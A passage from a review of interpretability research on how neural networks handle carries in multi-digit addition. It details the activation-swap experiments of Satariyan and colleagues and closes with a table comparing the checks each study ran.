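To test whether the network uses the carry, Satariyan and colleagues swapped activations between products with different carries. In at least 90% of cases, the two products had the same column sum. Suppose a column's digit products add up to 47 and it receives a carry of 10, which makes 57, so the correct digit is 7. The researchers replace the activation with one from a product whose column sum is also 47 but whose carry is 5. If the network uses that carry, it should now write 2.

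For column 3, swapping only the activation at the space before the digit had this effect in 46% of cases after block 2, 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4. Swaps at other tokens had almost no effect in those blocks. The researchers don't count swaps after block 5, because the activation there already determines the output. They also varied the difference between the two carries, and in column 3 the swap shifted the digit by that difference in 95–100% of cases, averaged over two networks.

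The network handled the carry into column 4 differently. Swapping at that column's space had no effect up to block 3 and worked in only 15% of cases after block 4. In blocks 2 and 3, swapping at the space before the digit to its left worked in 36–39% of cases. The network writes that digit first, and its prediction also depends on the carry into column 4. Satariyan and colleagues conclude that the network assembles the carry at that earlier space and then passes it on, which a probe at only one token could easily have missed.

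The researchers point out that the swaps can't distinguish the carry from the total it helps to produce. In the example, the inserted activation might hold the carry of 5 or the total of 52, and the network would write 2 in either case. The researchers suggest using pairs whose column sums end in different digits. With a column sum of 44 and a carry of 5, the other product's total would be 49. The network should then write 2 if the activation holds the carry and 9 if it holds the total. The ring's ordering after block 3 is evidence for the carry, but the detailed plot comes from a single network.

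### Which checks each study ran

The table compares the checks that the studies describe in their main text. A dash means the main text reports no such check. The proof by Lan and colleagues covers every input, so it needs no statistical checks.

| Study | Base rate | Correlated variables | Baseline | New conditions | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva and Lago-Fernández | – | Plots split by incoming carry | – | Other number bases, with new networks | – |
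| Lan and colleagues | Not needed | Settled by proof | Not needed | Numbers of any length | Effects follow from the equations |
| Kruthoff | Results split by type of sum | A column's own sum and its incoming carry compared | The layer's other head | Longer sums, after further training | Head, block and units set to zero |
| *Addition in Four Movements* | Balanced | – | Chance only | Other operations, for digits but not carries | – |
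| Sun and colleagues (no carry label) | Balanced | Operand digits probed | Most common answer | Word problems | – |
| *The Shape of Addition* | Balanced | Column sum and output digit probed | – | Four and five numbers, for the error pattern | Shifts in the final layer only |
| Satariyan and colleagues | Training data include many carries | Column sum matched | Swaps at other tokens | Other columns and networks | Swaps before the last block |
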